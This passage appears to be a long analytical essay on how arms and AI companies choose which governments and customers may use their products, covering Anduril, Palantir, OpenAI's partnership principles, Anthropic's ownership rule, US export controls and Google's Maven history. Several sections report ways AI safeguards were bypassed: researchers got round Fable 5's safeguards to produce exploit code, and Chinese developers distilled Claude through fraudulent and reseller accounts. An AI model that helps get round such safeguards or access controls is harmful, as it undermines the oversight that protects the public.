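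The US government would therefore have a say over military versions and probably over their resale. Its decisions matter a great deal in this case because in January 2024 a United Nations panel of experts said there were credible reports that the Emirates were arming the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group accused of mass killings in Sudan. The Emirates deny it. Luckey's rule would allow a sale as long as the US government licensed it. Helsing's rule would exclude the Emirates as undemocratic, and a rule based on conduct would at least require an answer to the panel's assessment.

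### Who should answer for the choice

Luckey's argument is strong against a company that wants to sell to buyers its government forbids, because supplying weapons can drag a country into a war and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive who misjudges that risk. It is much weaker against a company that declines a sale the law permits but doesn't require. If Anduril turned down a buyer the US government had approved, the government could still approve a rival's contract or send weapons from its own stocks.

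A company's refusal to sell a product can override American policy, or change what an army can do, only if nobody else can supply the product. Luckey's fear that executives will run foreign policy and the hope that they might restrain armies by turning them away therefore both depend on the lack of another supplier. Someone who thinks refusals are futile because a competitor will step in cannot consistently object that they take over the government's power.

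Luckey wants the United States to stop being the world's police and become its "gun store", arming countries that are willing to defend themselves. But he warned in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026) that the United States is no longer the only seller, because buyers can turn to China and Russia. If he is right, refusing a sale gives an American company or the American government only limited power over a foreign buyer.

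The government also only partly makes the choice that his rule assigns to it. Officials decide whether to approve sales that companies and foreign governments propose, but they don't normally assign customers to companies. Anduril designs products with its own money before it has a buyer, and it decides where to market them. An Anduril executive explained the partnership with EDGE by citing the group's importance in the Emirati defence industry and a shared interest in fielding systems quickly. Those are a company's reasons for choosing a partner, and Washington's approval came later.

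Companies also try to influence the officials who approve their sales. Luckey has discussed arms for Taiwan with Trump, Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. He has also lobbied in Taipei, where he urged Taiwan to ease regulatory barriers and make more weapons for export (Focus Taiwan, *Anduril founder urges Taiwan to expand defense production, exports*, 2026). None of this is improper, and officials need to hear from weapons makers, but a company that lobbies for sales and never refuses a legal one can only push policy towards more sales.

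Elected leaders may also disagree with each other. American law commits the United States to providing Taiwan with the means to defend itself, but Trump has questioned that commitment. In 2019, majorities in both chambers of Congress voted to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. The president wanted the sales to go ahead, and "what elected leaders allow" came to depend on his decision alone.

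Foreigners have no part in this process. In August 2018 the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen bombed a school bus with an American-made bomb and killed dozens of children. Their families could not vote anyone in Washington out of office. Luckey could correctly reply that the families didn't elect Anduril's executives either, but a company needs much less authority to refuse a sale than to make one against the government's wishes. When a sale needs the consent of both the government and the company, either can block a bad sale, but good sales may be blocked too.

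Luckey's rule of deferring to the government would not always protect a supplier from criminal liability, because a supplier that knows enough about a crime can be guilty of helping to commit it. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death because his firm had supplied Zyklon B gas to the SS, knowing that the SS was using it to murder prisoners. The fact that Tesch had served his own state did not excuse him. Nothing Anduril is known to have sold is remotely comparable, but Luckey's answer about North Korea sets no point at which the company would judge a government's request for itself.

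Anduril may also learn more about its customers' conduct than an ordinary arms maker would. Luckey told the Hoover Institution that the company sends employees to war zones to modify features of its systems, and that it had more people in the Middle East in May 2026 than before the fighting began. Helsing used similar knowledge of Ukraine when it withheld a function from its drones. Anduril could withhold functions too, because Luckey's rule covers only the choice of buyers. On a strict reading, however, the rule would bar Anduril from cutting off a customer over misuse that Washington tolerated.

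### Palantir's choice of sides

Palantir took a more openly political position when it listed its shares in 2020, writing in its securities filing, "We have chosen sides". It limited its government work to the United States, its allies and other countries "whose values align with liberal democracies", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Palantir waves the flag and embraces its U.S. government roots*. Palantir told investors that it would not consider sales to the Chinese Communist Party or host its platforms in China, and Tech Monitor quoted its explanation that such work would be "inconsistent with our culture and mission".

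Luckey's rule and Palantir's exclude many of the same governments, and it is hard to find one that Palantir has turned away but Anduril would have served. But Palantir's executives claim the right to choose which governments to serve, and Luckey says executives should not have that right. Palantir's stated policy would forbid sales to the Chinese government even if the US government decided they were acceptable, while Anduril's would allow them.

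Palantir's statement carries some weight because it appeared in a securities filing, and a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face legal penalties. The Verge reported that Palantir listed its refusal to work with the party among its business risks and warned that it might limit growth. But the filing described the policy at the time, and Palantir did not promise in it to keep the policy. The refusal also protected Palantir's intellectual property, a reason the company gave alongside privacy. The statement's reference to "allies" can include friendly governments that are not democracies, so Palantir could serve the Emirates without contradicting it.

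### Whether governments gain control by arming others

If the US government could reliably influence the armies it supplies, letting it choose the buyers would be a reasonable way to limit misuse, even if companies did nothing themselves. John Sislin tested part of this idea in *Arms as Influence* (1994). He collected cases between 1950 and 1992 in which the United States used arms supplies to try to change a recipient's behaviour, and looked for the conditions that went with success. Somewhat less than half of the attempts succeeded.

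That rate is higher than a sceptic might expect, but it is hard to interpret. Governments probably make demands most often when they expect to get their way, which would raise the rate. The data also leave out recipients that behave well because they fear losing their supplies, since nobody had to threaten them, and this would make American influence look weaker than it is. Deciding what counts as success also takes judgement. In May 2024 President Biden held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs to discourage Israel from a full assault on the city of Rafah. Israel went ahead, but American officials later described the operation as more limited than the one they had feared, so researchers could count the case as either a failure or a partial success.

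Newer statistical work is less encouraging. *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (2011), by Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li, compared American military aid with recipients' behaviour towards the United States from 1990 to 2004. With limited exceptions, countries that received more aid went on to cooperate less. One explanation is that a government that knows the United States needs it can take the aid and ignore American requests. However, the study measured cooperation in foreign policy, and a government can support American diplomacy while its army treats civilians badly. The study also examined aid rather than sales, and a customer that pays for its weapons may respond differently.

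Oeindrila Dube and Suresh Naidu studied the local effects of military aid more directly. *Bases, Bullets, and Ballots* (2015) compares Colombian municipalities with and without army bases as American military aid rose and fell. When aid increased, paramilitary attacks rose more in municipalities with bases, but guerrilla attacks did not. The likely reason is that some of the aid reached the paramilitaries through soldiers who colluded with them. The evidence comes from one country, but it shows how a supplier that chooses an elected government as its customer can still strengthen armed groups it never meant to supply.

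Cutting off a service can work faster than withholding weapons, because an army can fight for months with stored shells but needs new intelligence every day. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, including access to satellite images supplied through an American government programme. Within about a week Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States restored the support.

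AI weapons that depend on regular updates could give their supplier similar leverage. Under Luckey's rule, Washington would decide when Anduril used that leverage. Fortune asked whether his deference would reassure other governments or unnerve them, and the answer probably depends on how much they trust the current president. A buyer worried about being cut off could demand the source code, which Helsing gave Germany for one system, and maintain the software itself.

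## OpenAI and Anthropic: deciding which countries may use a general-purpose model

Anduril knows which army is buying each of its drones. OpenAI and Anthropic know much less about most of their customers, because they sell the same general-purpose models to students, hospitals, software firms and armed forces. They choose a few governments to work with directly and set general rules about which countries' residents and companies may open an account. OpenAI has explained more about how it chooses governments, while Anthropic has explained more about its rules for opening accounts.

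### OpenAI's test for governments

OpenAI published its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* on 8 July 2026. The principles cover police, military and intelligence work, and they apply to OpenAI's existing contract with the US Department of War. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), David Kris, a former head of the US Justice Department's national security division, helped the company with the drafting process, which included listening sessions with staff.

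OpenAI gives priority to partners who share its values, by which it means governments committed to using the technology lawfully, accountably and for the benefit of their populations. It gives the United States special status as its home country and expects to work with American allies too. Its main argument is that the balance of power could shift against democratic government and human rights if authoritarian states obtain advanced AI while the United States and its allies go without.

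But OpenAI concedes that some important American allies and partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". In those cases, a country's strategic alignment may count but should not be decisive by itself. OpenAI says it will also consider democratic governance, individual rights, respect for human rights, oversight, the strength of legal and accountability systems, and the risks of the particular deployment. Helsing sells only to countries it considers democratic enough, whereas OpenAI treats democracy as one consideration among several and could accept an undemocratic ally for a low-risk use.

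OpenAI judges the deployment as well as the country, which solves a problem with Helsing's rule. It could help a monarchy's health ministry track an epidemic and still refuse to help the interior ministry search phone records. But OpenAI has not said how much each factor counts or named a country that fails, so someone who wanted to justify a profitable partnership with an autocracy could probably do it within these principles.

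A government that passes the test still faces limits on how it may use the model. OpenAI says it will not support any partner in mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, or attempts to evade the law and its oversight. It does not rule out offensive military operations, and it allows some work on targeting after closer review. In 2024 OpenAI described a simpler limit that barred anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. The company calls the new principles an evolution in its approach. The policy became more permissive on the use of force within two years, which is relevant to whether company policies last.

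OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end a partnership if it finds "sustained or systemic misalignment" with a partner. But it accepts that it may have limited visibility into a partner's work in highly sensitive settings. It wants the government's own oversight officials to do most of the monitoring, with audit logs or automated misuse detection added where the risk is high. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* explains that oversight is difficult even in a democracy because AI can act on outdated information or mistaken assumptions so fast that errors spread before manual checks catch them.

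OpenAI's plan depends on inspectors, courts and legislators who can contradict the government. In an autocracy, they usually answer to the same ruler as the agency they are supposed to oversee. OpenAI's main safeguard is therefore weakest where the company most needs it, with partners outside its democracy-based framework. But OpenAI also says it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate body can meaningfully oversee them. If it applied that standard strictly, it would exclude most autocracies from sensitive work.

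OpenAI expects its decisions to form a kind of "case law". It promises to share these precedents within the company, as far as legal and security duties allow, but not with the public. Outsiders can see some of the partners it has chosen. In the month before it published the principles, OpenAI set up cyber-defence partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions, and it already worked with Britain. All of these countries are democracies and American allies, so outsiders can learn little from the list about how OpenAI would decide a difficult case.

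### Anthropic's country list and ownership rule

Anthropic restricts Claude to people who are physically in a supported country and have a phone number from one, according to its *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. The list of supported countries has never tracked how democratic countries are. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries* pointed out that in 2023, a few months after its launch, the chatbot was available in 95 countries but not in Canada. The list has also included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic attributes its regional restrictions to legal, regulatory and security risks, so a country's absence does not necessarily reflect a judgement about its government.

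A Chinese firm can easily get around a rule based on location by opening an office in Singapore. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic closed part of this gap by barring organisations controlled by owners in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the organisations operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The ban includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

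If a Beijing company owns 70% of a Singapore subsidiary, the subsidiary exceeds Anthropic's 50% ownership threshold and loses access. If the Beijing company owns 40% and no other owner is from an unsupported region, the subsidiary is below the threshold, but Anthropic could still exclude it if the ownership structure gives Beijing control in some other way. The threshold makes clear cases easy to decide, and the broader wording about control is meant to cover investors who keep their holdings at 49% to avoid it.

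Anthropic restricted access by ownership partly for military reasons. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. Anthropic argued that subsidiaries abroad could use Claude to build products that end up with hostile armed forces and spy agencies, or to train competing models. The rule therefore excludes customers because of what their owners' government could force them to do. It blocks a Chinese-owned games studio with no connection to the army but not a European contractor that secretly works for a Chinese military institute.

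Anthropic's block on sales to Chinese firms would affect its revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so a loss of $250 million would have been around 5%. No law required the company to give up that income, so this is better evidence of a free choice than anything known about Helsing. Anthropic also had a commercial motive, since some of the excluded firms were developing rival models.

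An expert quoted in the Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called Anthropic's policy the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. OpenAI had already blocked developers in China from its service in July 2024, but based on location rather than ownership.

### How excluded users still get access

Someone in an excluded country can buy access from a reseller, who opens accounts in a supported country and passes requests through those accounts. The traffic then appears to Anthropic to come from the reseller. A firm can also use a subsidiary whose real owners are hard to trace.

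Excluded developers can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. They send the model a very large number of questions and train their own model to imitate its answers. The supplier can close their accounts when it notices, but it can't take back the answers or disable the copy.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One reseller network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the copying with ordinary customers' requests to make it harder to spot. These figures include only what Anthropic detected. Anthropic warned that copied abilities could end up in military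 and surveillance systems, but the figures are not evidence that any armed force used them.

The numbers show how much excluded use can get past a country rule, but also how much a company can see when it runs a model on its own servers. A drone maker could not count how many times an excluded buyer had flown one of its drones. Anthropic gained more visibility with Fable 5 by keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. Such records help mainly with ordinary accounts, not classified networks.

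### Data centres and money in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies are hard cases for both companies because they are rich partners of the United States but not democracies. In May 2025, a week after President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, OpenAI announced a data centre project there called Stargate UAE. The Emirati company G42 was to build a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI and the American company Oracle to operate, and the partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

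OpenAI presented its projects abroad as a way to spread "democratic AI". In describing its security approach to these projects, OpenAI said that working closely with the US government was the best way to support countries that would rather build on democratic technology than on authoritarian versions designed to consolidate power. The company also needed computing power, and the Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres as part of the arrangement.

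Critics in Washington worried mainly about China. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said it was unclear how the Gulf states would keep American chips from reaching China. A more basic objection is that "democratic AI" describes where the technology comes from, not who will have power over it. Emirati citizens cannot vote out the government that hosts the data centre. A UN panel had linked that government to arms for Sudan's Rapid Support Forces.

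A country can host a data centre without using its models in war, and nobody has shown that Stargate UAE serves the Emirati armed forces. Under the plan, OpenAI keeps some leverage because it helps operate the site and can withhold new models. But the Emirates control the land, the electricity and physical access to the chips. As OpenAI moves more of its computing there, it would have more to lose by offending the Emirates.

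Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to this kind of dependence in a message to staff that WIRED published in July 2025. He opposed building large training clusters in the Middle East because authoritarian governments could use control of the AI supply chain to gain military dominance or pressure democracies. But he also explained in the message why Anthropic would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar.

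Amodei acknowledged that the plan would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a "pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He added that Anthropic had failed to prevent a race among AI companies for Gulf money, and that rivals seemed willing to go further and run their largest training projects in the Gulf. A company that held back alone would be at a disadvantage, and joint action by suppliers is supposed to solve that problem.

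Amodei expected people to accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, and they did. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its shares in Anthropic, the company had reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. Amodei argued that Anthropic would accept only a narrow financial investment that gave the investor no control. Such an investment does differ from handing over a data centre. But he also conceded that the hope of further investment gives a government some soft power over a company, whereas customer screening is meant to give the company influence over the government.

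Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an investment round that Anthropic announced on 2 September 2025, two days before the company introduced its ownership rule for customers. In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, co-led another round. Anthropic can defend taking this money while excluding Chinese-owned customers, because a small shareholder does not receive the model's weights or any special right to use it. Limiting the ownership rule to unsupported regions is harder to explain. A Gulf monarchy can also compel the companies it controls to cooperate with its intelligence services, so Anthropic's argument for the rule applies to those companies even though the rule does not cover them.

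### When Washington chooses the customers

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could override all of these rules. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for cyber-defence. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained. Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

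According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other comes from a rule on military-intelligence users. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that officials were concerned that military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries could misuse advanced models. Anthropic had given a similar reason for its ownership rule nine months earlier. The company and the government agreed on whom to keep out, but the government's method also excluded Britain, Japan and Anthropic's American customers.

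People still disagree about what caused the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the Chinese-developed Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

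The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports another explanation for the dispute, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. If that started the dispute, it was directly about who may choose a model's foreign customers.

The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. It had also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, tell them about serious ways to get around its safeguards, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the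 result a fragile truce.

Amodei had argued that month that the government should have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, notes that Amodei had also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein says Anthropic instead got a "standardless export letter" based on contested facts and personality conflicts, sent while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. Someone who agrees with Luckey that elected governments should choose the buyers could accept the government's authority here and still want it to follow published rules.

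OpenAI's freedom to choose also shrank. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of federally vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for advanced models but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In October it was still unclear whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026). OpenAI can therefore apply its principles for choosing allied partners only within unpublished limits.

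A foreign government now has to worry about Washington's decisions as well as the supplier's. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, warns that decisions about who gets access to advanced models are quietly moving out of open politics. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that each sudden interruption in access pushes governments and companies towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. The American framework does little about these models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

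### What autocracies buy from China

The best available statistics on whether an undemocratic government can find another AI supplier are about surveillance technology. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) studied international sales of facial-recognition AI between 2008 and 2021. They searched the sources behind a Carnegie Endowment report on surveillance, as well as the websites and press coverage of the companies in that report and of 2,878 surveillance-AI companies in a financial database. Software extracted the details, and a person checked each deal. They found 1,636 deals, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had the most export deals, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

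A simple count could mislead, because China may sell more of everything to certain countries. The researchers therefore compared facial recognition with other advanced goods, such as robotics and genomics products. For each pair of countries, they recorded whether there was any trade in each technology, and they adjusted for the size of the two economies and the distance between them. This let them test whether Chinese exporters favoured autocracies more in facial recognition than in other technologies. The study groups autocracies with weak democracies, meaning countries that score below 7 on the Polity scale, which runs from -10 to 10.

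Relative to other technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell facial recognition to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The standard error is 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42. The American figure was minus 1.5 points, with a standard error of nearly 8. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years when they had more protests and other unrest. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in their purchases from the United States, or in mature democracies' purchases from China.

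The researchers also considered whether American companies' refusals to sell explained China's tilt towards autocracies. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had announced restrictions. IBM's depended on regime type, Microsoft's applied to police departments and Google's applied to all governments. In deals made before the first restriction, in 2018, China's tilt towards autocracies was smaller but still present. American exports, if anything, leaned more towards mature democracies before the restrictions than after them. Company policy therefore does not seem to have created the pattern, though the test can't show what happened to any particular buyer that a company refused.

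In the study's main sample, autocracies and weak democracies made nearly two thirds of their import deals with countries other than China and the United States. On average, each had 8.5 deals, including 2.2 with China and 0.8 with the United States. Most of their recorded deals would have been unaffected even if China and every American company had refused to sell to them.

The data include only announced deals, and the researchers knew the value of only about 5% of them. A large police system and a small pilot project therefore count equally, and secret contracts don't appear. American companies might also be reluctant to announce sales to autocracies, but the results comparing China with other exporters were very similar when the researchers left the United States out. The study also doesn't prove that the technology keeps autocrats in power. Countries that bought it from China during unrest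 tended to see the quality of their elections decline, but Beraja and colleagues think both the purchases and the decline may result from a government's decision to tighten control. Countries that bought it from the United States during unrest showed a similar but less certain decline.

Facial recognition is also an imperfect guide to general-purpose models. Chinese firms gained an unusual advantage in facial recognition because police contracts at home gave them huge amounts of surveillance video for training, but American companies have usually led in language models. An army that wants a model to translate documents or find simple software flaws can already use a Chinese one, as Anthropic's test of Kimi K2.7 suggests. The most advanced abilities are harder to replace. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5, it said that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any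 other. Refusing an army access to such a model can delay it until another supplier has an equivalent, unless the army gets access through a reseller first.

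## Google and Project Maven: refusing a military project and later returning

In 2018 Google gave up a military AI project because its employees objected, and the Pentagon continued the project without it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how American drones in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars recorded more footage than analysts could watch, so some of it went unreviewed. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 so that software could review the footage first. Google helped it apply computer-vision models that picked out objects such as vehicles and marked them for an analyst to check.

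Google said the technology was for non-offensive uses only. But a vehicle that an analyst finds in the video may be a target, and *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the video analysis as part of the military's targeting work.

The contract was small for Google. The head of its cloud business reportedly told staff it was worth $9 million, although leaked emails showed that colleagues hoped it would grow to as much as $250 million a year. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, which left the Pentagon nine months to find a replacement.

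A week later Google published a set of principles for its work on AI, in which it promised to build neither AI weapons nor surveillance tools that breach international norms. It said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The principles restricted what Google would build but did not exclude any government as a customer. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some required certifications, so it might have lost anyway.

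No law required Google to leave Maven, and the Pentagon did not punish it for leaving. The case is therefore a good test of what a company can achieve by freely refusing military work.

### What happened to Maven

Soon after Google withdrew, Palantir replaced it and has been the project's main industry partner since, according to CSIS. The exact date isn't public, but the press reported in December 2019 that Palantir had taken over Google's role, so the gap after Google's contract expired lasted at most nine months. The project probably never stopped, because other contractors, including the start-up Clarifai, had worked on it alongside Google.

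The software that labels video is now one part of a much larger product, Palantir's Maven Smart System. The system combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on a single map. A user can select a target that the software has detected, compare the distance, time and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result.

In May 2024 Palantir received a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System with a ceiling of $480 million. HigherGov, a procurement database, lists the contract as sole source, meaning without competing bids. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the contract was meant to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations around the world. That September a separate $99.8 million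 contract opened the system to every service branch, according to GovConWire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024). In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the first contract's ceiling by $795 million, to $1.275 billion, because it expected demand to surge, according to DefenseScoop (2025), which spoke to officials familiar with the decision. The Pentagon may spend less than the new ceiling, which is more than 100 times the reported value of Google's contract.

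The number of users grew just as fast, from more than 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The two later figures come from a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for coordinating strikes. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

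Maven has also helped American forces attack more quickly. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army unit of roughly 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. The Pentagon's AI chief put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Some of these figures come from officials who were promoting the system, and a count of targets doesn't show how many strikes hit the right people.

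Google's refusal had no visible effect on this growth. It may have delayed Maven by some months, and nobody can know what Google would have built if it had stayed. But in the simple model of refusal, r, the probability that another supplier steps in, turned out to be 1. Palantir, which replaced Google, may even have done more with the project than Google would have, because it wanted military work and most of its employees had joined knowing that.

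The protest at Google may have encouraged the Pentagon to adopt its own ethical principles for AI in February 2020. If so, the employees had some effect on the rules for military AI, though none on its availability. It is hard to say how much those principles have restrained anyone.

Google was also easy to replace because it left early, when Maven was a small project that few soldiers relied on. Palantir would be much harder to replace in 2026. The Pentagon's AI chief said Palantir's software has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A threat by Palantir to leave would put far more pressure on the Pentagon than Google's departure did, but Palantir has shown no wish to restrain the Pentagon in this way.

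### How Google's policy changed

The refusal made Google wary of American defence projects in general for several years, and its pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted more than six years. Management also became more careful about dissent. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company shut down its internal social network and many mailing lists, which made it harder for employees to organise.

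Google had started to return to defence work before it dropped the pledge. In December 2022 it was one of four companies to win a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. When it removed the pledge in February 2025, two of its executives argued that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. Google used this argument to explain why it was loosening its limits on what it would build, whereas Helsing uses a similar one to explain turning some governments away.

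In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would, among other aims, "improve military advantage", with uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Google's Gemini model then powered GenAI.mil, a chatbot portal for Pentagon staff. The portal grew from 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million a day by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

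### The classified agreement of 2026

On 27 April 2026 Google amended its existing contract to make Gemini available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The agreement says the technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control. Lawyers told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, though some press accounts described it as a ban.

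IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that the agreement also states that Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, concluded that Google would have to remove any safeguard in the model that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. Under these terms, Google would have little power to act even if it discovered a use it disliked. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract gave firmer guarantees about surveillance, but cautioned that OpenAI had released only part of the text.

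Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seemed to have limited knowledge of how the Pentagon deploys its models (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). Google replied that it reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes its usage policy and AI principles. It was describing what it does before signing a contract and did not say what it can see afterwards.

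Google still refuses some military work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Google seems willing to supply general-purpose models but not to build specific weapons. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* and its later coverage show that the withdrawal and the classified deal came close together, and The Next Web doubts that the distinction means much on a classified network. A military customer with access to the model can connect it to other software without Google's help.

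Before the classified agreement became public, more than 560 employees signed an open letter against it, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. That is roughly a quarter of the 2018 total, although the company has more than doubled in size since then. Management told staff that Google "proudly" works with the US military. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind employees then tried to form a union and discussed refusing to work on core products such as Gemini.

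Several people resigned over the following months, but Google has kept the agreement. A Google director left in June, saying management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, described his failed internal campaign in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, left in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli governments.

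Google employees had less bargaining power in 2026 than in 2018, partly because technology companies had been cutting jobs. Google also had more reason to resist employee pressure. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused them. Google was therefore less free to turn down the Pentagon, because it could expect to be punished as well as lose the contract, whereas in 2018 it would have lost only the contract.

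The Pentagon also needed Google less. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August 2026 it added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the portal, which had started with Gemini. If Google withdrew, the portal's users would still have two other models.

### Whether other AI firms would refuse

The protest at Google attracted so much attention that it can give a misleading impression of the industry. In a doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) studied why AI firms do or don't take US defence contracts. He invited 370 US firms whose products could have military uses to take a survey, and 111 completed it. Most respondents were senior executives. He then interviewed 15 of them, choosing firms that differed in size, location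 and experience with the Pentagon.

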